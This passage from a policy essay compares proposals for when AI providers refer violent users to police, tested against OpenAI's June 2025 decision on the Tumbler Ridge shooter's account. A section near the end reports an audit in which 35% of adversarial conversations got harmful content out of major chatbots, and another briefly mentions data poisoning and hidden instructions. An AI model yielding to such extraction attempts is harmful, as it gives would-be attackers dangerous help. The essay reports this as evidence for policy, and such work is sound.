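No single proposal both gives AI providers all the powers they would need and adequately protects their users. The most promising start is a narrow rule on police referrals that protects a provider whether it reports a user or, after a proper review, decides not to. An outside body could then take the cases that the provider's own reviewers can't settle. But given what OpenAI knew in June 2025, none of the main proposals would have guaranteed that Van Rootselaar's conversations were sent to the police.

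The test for each proposal is whether it gives the provider the information to judge a case, permission to act, and protection if it acts in good faith, and whether it gives the user a check on mistakes.

### A narrow referral rule

Cheon and colleagues turned their criteria for justified referrals into a rule that a company could adopt without waiting for a legislature. A human would decide whether to report a user, and would normally do so only over an imminent danger to an identifiable target. The police would receive the relevant excerpts and enough detail to identify the user, and would need legal process for anything more. Once the danger had passed, the company would tell the user, unless that would obstruct an investigation, increase the risk or break a legal duty of confidentiality. If it didn't tell the user, it would have to record why.

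They try their criteria on four cases. A user who vents about wanting to kill people, with no means, date or preparation, gets at most a pointer to counselling. The company reports a user who writes that he will hurt a particular person tonight with a knife he owns. It may also report someone who has bought a gun for an attack but set no date, if it has published that exception beforehand. If a user plans to harm his family and then kill himself, the police hear about the threat to the family and a crisis service deals with the suicide risk. (That last division is too neat. Both risks are in the same house, and an officer at the door needs to know that the man inside is suicidal.)

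NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* proposes something similar. It combines human-reviewed referrals for credible, specific and imminent threats with provider discretion in less clear cases. Providers would have to maintain, publish and follow a "violence escalation policy", but would have no general duty to monitor. The requirement to follow the policy matters most, because today a company's promises are enforceable only through indirect claims such as deception.

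Neither plan would give a provider new information about the user. Lack of permission to report isn't the main problem either, at least for threats to life. The Tyee (2026) argues that Canada's emergency exception suits clear-cut crises, not the uncertain signs that appear in chats, and that this uncertainty encourages companies to do nothing. But Canadian law separately permits reporting crimes, so the uncertainty is smaller than the article suggests. An explicit provision for AI providers would still be easy to write.

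Legislators would have to provide the protection. They could copy the immunity for reports of child abuse material and make it depend on human review, minimal data and later notice. They should also protect a documented decision not to report, because if the law protected only reports, a provider in doubt would report, as banks do. This second protection could be limited to companies that applied their published criteria honestly. Victims' families would still object that it could have blocked the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, but it would not apply if OpenAI's managers overruled investigators to protect the company's image, as survivors allege and OpenAI denies.

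Cheon and colleagues would have a judge review the case after the referral, before the state could use a conversation to punish the user for writing it. The review wouldn't prevent a police visit. Their model is an American law that bars the use of addiction-treatment records against a patient without the patient's consent or a court order. The judge could ask whether the referral met the criteria and whether the user had done anything beyond writing. The outcome for the Florida woman whom prosecutors charged over her messages to Claude would depend largely on whether she really had a new gun and had taken any step toward using it. The review would have done little for the Palm Beach man, because prosecutors could use his chats as ordinary evidence of stalking.

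A narrow reporting rule will miss people who reveal neither a target nor a date, and some of them will go on to kill. Cheon and colleagues accept this, though their exception for concrete preparations means the rule would miss fewer people. For lesser concerns they prefer warnings, account restrictions and counselling, because a wider rule would mean reporting people for what they might do, even though their conversations contain no plan.

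### An outside body for doubtful cases

Van Dort proposes a tipline and a panel of experts, but she doesn't separate two versions of the idea. In the wide version, providers send in everything their algorithms flag as a serious threat, which in the worked example meant the chats of about 100,000 harmless people a year. In the narrow version, the experts review only "difficult cases". If the provider's staff read the flagged chats first, reported clear threats directly to the police and passed on only the doubtful ones, the panel might receive about 9,000 conversations. That is the number of extra harmless users whom cautious reviewers reported in the same example.

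Reviewing 9,000 cases at half an hour each would occupy two or three full-time experts. Providing fast decisions would require more staff than the caseload alone, because keeping even one desk open day and night takes about five people. The panel would also need a deadline, set in hours, after which the decision would return to the provider.

It is harder to decide what the experts may see. A provider could send the text without the user's name and identify the user only if the panel thought the case serious. That would protect privacy fairly well, but the experts would know no more about the user than the provider's reviewers did. The missing facts, such as earlier police visits or a gun in the house, are mostly in police records. Access to those records would make the panel far more useful but also tie it much more closely to the police. In the United States, it would also need new legal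 permission. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception may not allow disclosure in a doubtful case or to a panel outside government.

Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, a health researcher quoted by Simon Fraser University (2026), wants an independent digital safety commission to do this triage in Canada. He says OpenAI made "a clinical-style risk assessment it was never equipped to make". Bill C-34 would create a commission with a similar name, but the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) describes its job as enforcing the new rules and supporting victims. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) also describes a regulator with substantial powers to investigate and enforce. Triage should probably go to a separate body, because otherwise the commission might have to decide whether to fine a company for following the commission's own advice.

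Critics could fairly say that a panel adds another reader and another delay while letting the company avoid blame. But the provider could remain responsible for sending cases promptly and for what the chatbot does in the meantime. If the panel received cases from every company and the police told it what they found, it could also learn better than any provider which warning signs indicate a real threat. At present a company that reports a user may never hear whether it was right.

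### Limits on monitoring and on what providers keep

Some governments may go further and require providers to monitor. For that case de Mello Barreto suggests a set of restraints, with biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in mind, not lone gunmen:

- Software scans only for indicators of catastrophic risk that the rules define in advance.
- Providers may not hand over unflagged conversations in bulk.
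- They delete the collected data after a set period unless a warrant preserves it.
- Police may use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if they come across evidence of something else.
- Independent boards check that the monitoring doesn't spread to new subjects.
- Users can sue over improper access or sharing.

He draws on the American bank record-keeping law of 1970, which the Supreme Court upheld in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Court did so partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records and because the duty covered particular kinds of transaction. He thinks monitoring chats may need stronger safeguards, because chats expose far more than bank records do.

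This plan would give providers more information and users the strongest checks of any proposal here. It would do little to protect providers, because the right to sue adds a risk. A safe harbour could coexist with that right if the right covered only careless or unauthorised sharing, and not honest mistakes about danger.

The limit on police use is the hardest part to defend. An investigator who opened a flagged chat about pathogens and found evidence of child abuse would have to ignore it. But without any limit, a scanning power that the public accepted because of pandemics could be extended to anything. Cheon and colleagues propose a compromise that is easier to defend. Police could use a conversation as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules, and court review would apply only when the state wants to punish the words themselves.

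Deleting conversations can also deprive detectives of evidence. A six-month limit would have erased Van Rootselaar's June 2025 conversations before the attack. But anything a provider keeps for safety can also be used for other purposes. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis describes how a federal court ordered OpenAI in December 2025 to give its opponents in a copyright case 20 million ChatGPT conversations, nearly all from people with no part in the dispute.

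Christakis makes nineteen recommendations to providers, courts, regulators and legislators. He favours repairing existing law over replacing it, and wants to combine policy protections with technical ones. He counts contracts and the everyday choices of engineering and security teams as policy, along with law. The technical protections are designs that stop a provider from reading a conversation at all. On May 13, 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode with such a design, in which sealed hardware processes the user's chat with Meta's AI.

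If Meta can't read a conversation, it can't report it wrongly, but as Christakis acknowledges, it also can't report a real threat. The chatbot could still refuse to help and suggest a crisis service, though nobody else would learn of the danger. Legislators who want more referrals will have to decide whether to permit such products. Banning them would take a strong protection away from every user so that companies could look for a very few dangerous people.

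### An information-sharing centre for AI companies

Two plans share the name AI-ISAC (AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center). The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for a centre under the Department of Homeland Security that would share warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, object that this version serves organisations that use AI and leaves out the companies that develop it. The centre they propose would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the large data-centre operators, and agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency.

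Banerjee and Aarne propose that companies report incidents and new methods of attack, and that the government supply intelligence about the attackers. They also want an explicit safe harbour, because existing antitrust protections may not cover warnings about attacks such as data poisoning, which corrupts the material a model learns from.

Neither centre appears to have opened by early December 2026. In February, a senior official at the government's cybersecurity agency called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). On November 12, a presidential task force discussed how AI developers might report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but it adopted no rule and created no new legal protection, EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports.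 DHS has set up a new council on threats to critical infrastructure, but without the liability protections that its predecessor offered companies, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

Even the broader centre would do little about violent users. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned with people who tamper with models, for example by planting hidden instructions, and someone planning to shoot his co-workers isn't attacking the model. The centre would be more useful against organised hackers. To handle information about individual users, it would need rules on personal data, which Banerjee and Aarne's recommendation does not include. Expiry dates and automatic corrections would be a start.

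With the FBI and the National Security Agency as members, a list of suspicious users could become a government watchlist that no court had approved. The centre could avoid this by keeping one channel for methods of attack, which government agencies would see, and another for information about accounts, which would pass only between companies. A company that thought a user was about to kill someone could still call the police.

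### Asking less of providers

Legislators can also narrow the gap by asking for steps that providers can already take without new permission and without knowing who the user is. For example, a provider can publish its referral criteria and the number of users it reports, direct people to crisis services, and stop its chatbot from helping with weapons or attack plans. Bill C-34 mostly takes this approach.

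Moore, Lin and Ong (2026), three researchers who testified in Canada, asked for rules requiring companies to publish evaluations of their chatbots and their processes for referring users in crisis. They also suggested a trusted outside evaluator, which would be better than letting companies assess themselves. They want the rules to protect adults as well as children, because everyone harmed by AI companions in their study was an adult.

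A chatbot's refusals are an unreliable safeguard on their own. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI with 420 conversations designed to extract harmful content, and 145 of them (35%) fully succeeded. The results varied widely between systems, and some almost always refused. The auditors were trying to defeat the safeguards, so an ordinary user would probably succeed less often, but someone planning an attack may have weeks to keep trying. The results support requiring companies with weaker safeguards to catch up with the better ones.

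Dangerous users could also learn from published criteria what to leave out. Cheon and colleagues therefore propose that companies disclose the kinds of facts that decide a referral, such as a target or a weapon, but not how the detector works. Publishing the number of referrals would not help these users.

The main weakness of asking less is that nobody outside the company learns about a dangerous person. The Tyee said OpenAI's ban left Van Rootselaar "disconnected from any intervention pathway". A crisis service staffed by people is one such pathway, but only for a user who wants help. These measures can therefore reduce the number of referrals needed, but they can't replace referrals for clear threats.

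### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Information for the provider | Permission to act | Protection in good faith | Check for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow referral rule | Nothing new | Mostly exists for threats to life | Strong if legislators add a safe harbour | Human review, later notice, a judge before punishment |
| Outside body | Expert advice, and police records if the law allows | Needs new law in the US | Shared responsibility for doubtful cases | A second opinion from outside the company |
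| Limits on required monitoring | More, for catastrophic risks | Would come with the duty | Little | Deletion, oversight boards, a right to sue |
| Broader AI-ISAC | Attack methods and intelligence | Partly exists for cyber threats | Proposed | None without rules on personal data |
| Asking less | Nothing new | Not needed | Seldom needed | Published criteria and counts |

### The June 2025 decision under each proposal

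A fair test has to leave out what OpenAI learned later, including the attack and the second account. In June 2025 the company had conversations about gun violence from an account that its software had flagged several times, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. Its staff disagreed about alerting Canadian police, so the company evidently had some idea where the user was. Outsiders still can't read most of the conversations, which limits how fully they can apply the test.

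A **narrow referral rule** would probably have produced the same decision. If OpenAI was right that nothing suggested an imminent attack, it could have referred her only under Cheon and colleagues' exception, which requires evidence of real preparation, such as getting a weapon for an attack. Even then, the company could have reported her but would not have had to. The NYU standard of a credible, specific and imminent threat is at least as strict as OpenAI's own threshold was. A safe harbour might have made a report easier, but OpenAI did not give fear of lawsuits as a reason for its caution.

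With an **outside body**, a panel of experts would have made the decision instead of the company. The case would have counted as doubtful because employees disagreed, which is a good practical test, and under Van Dort's wide version the automated flag alone would have been enough to refer it. Whether the experts would have called the police is a matter of judgment. If the panel could have consulted the RCMP, it might have learned of the visits to Van Rootselaar's home, depending on what police had on file by then. Counting that possibility isn't hindsight, because the panel would make the same check in every doubtful case.

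**Limits on required monitoring.** De Mello Barreto's indicators cover only catastrophes, so they would not have flagged her. In a sealed chat like those Meta now offers, OpenAI would have seen nothing and had no grounds for the ban.

**Information-sharing centre.** Neither version would have made any difference, because she wasn't attacking a model and the question was whether to tell the police.

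**Asking less.** Publishing the threshold would not have lowered it. But the proposed requirements in Bill C-34 might have led the chatbot to break off the conversation and offer her a crisis service, unless she had presented her scenarios as fiction.

Only OpenAI's own change would supposedly have reversed the decision not to report the account. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported it under its looser criteria. But she wrote this after eight people had died, and it is hard to judge such conversations afresh once you know how they ended. OpenAI could test the claim by changing the identifying details in the June 2025 conversations, mixing them with similar ones that led to no violence, and giving the whole set to reviewers who don't know which is which. If the reviewers picked out the June 2025 conversations but also half of the others, the looser criteria would have caught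 the user only by also sending police to a great many harmless people.
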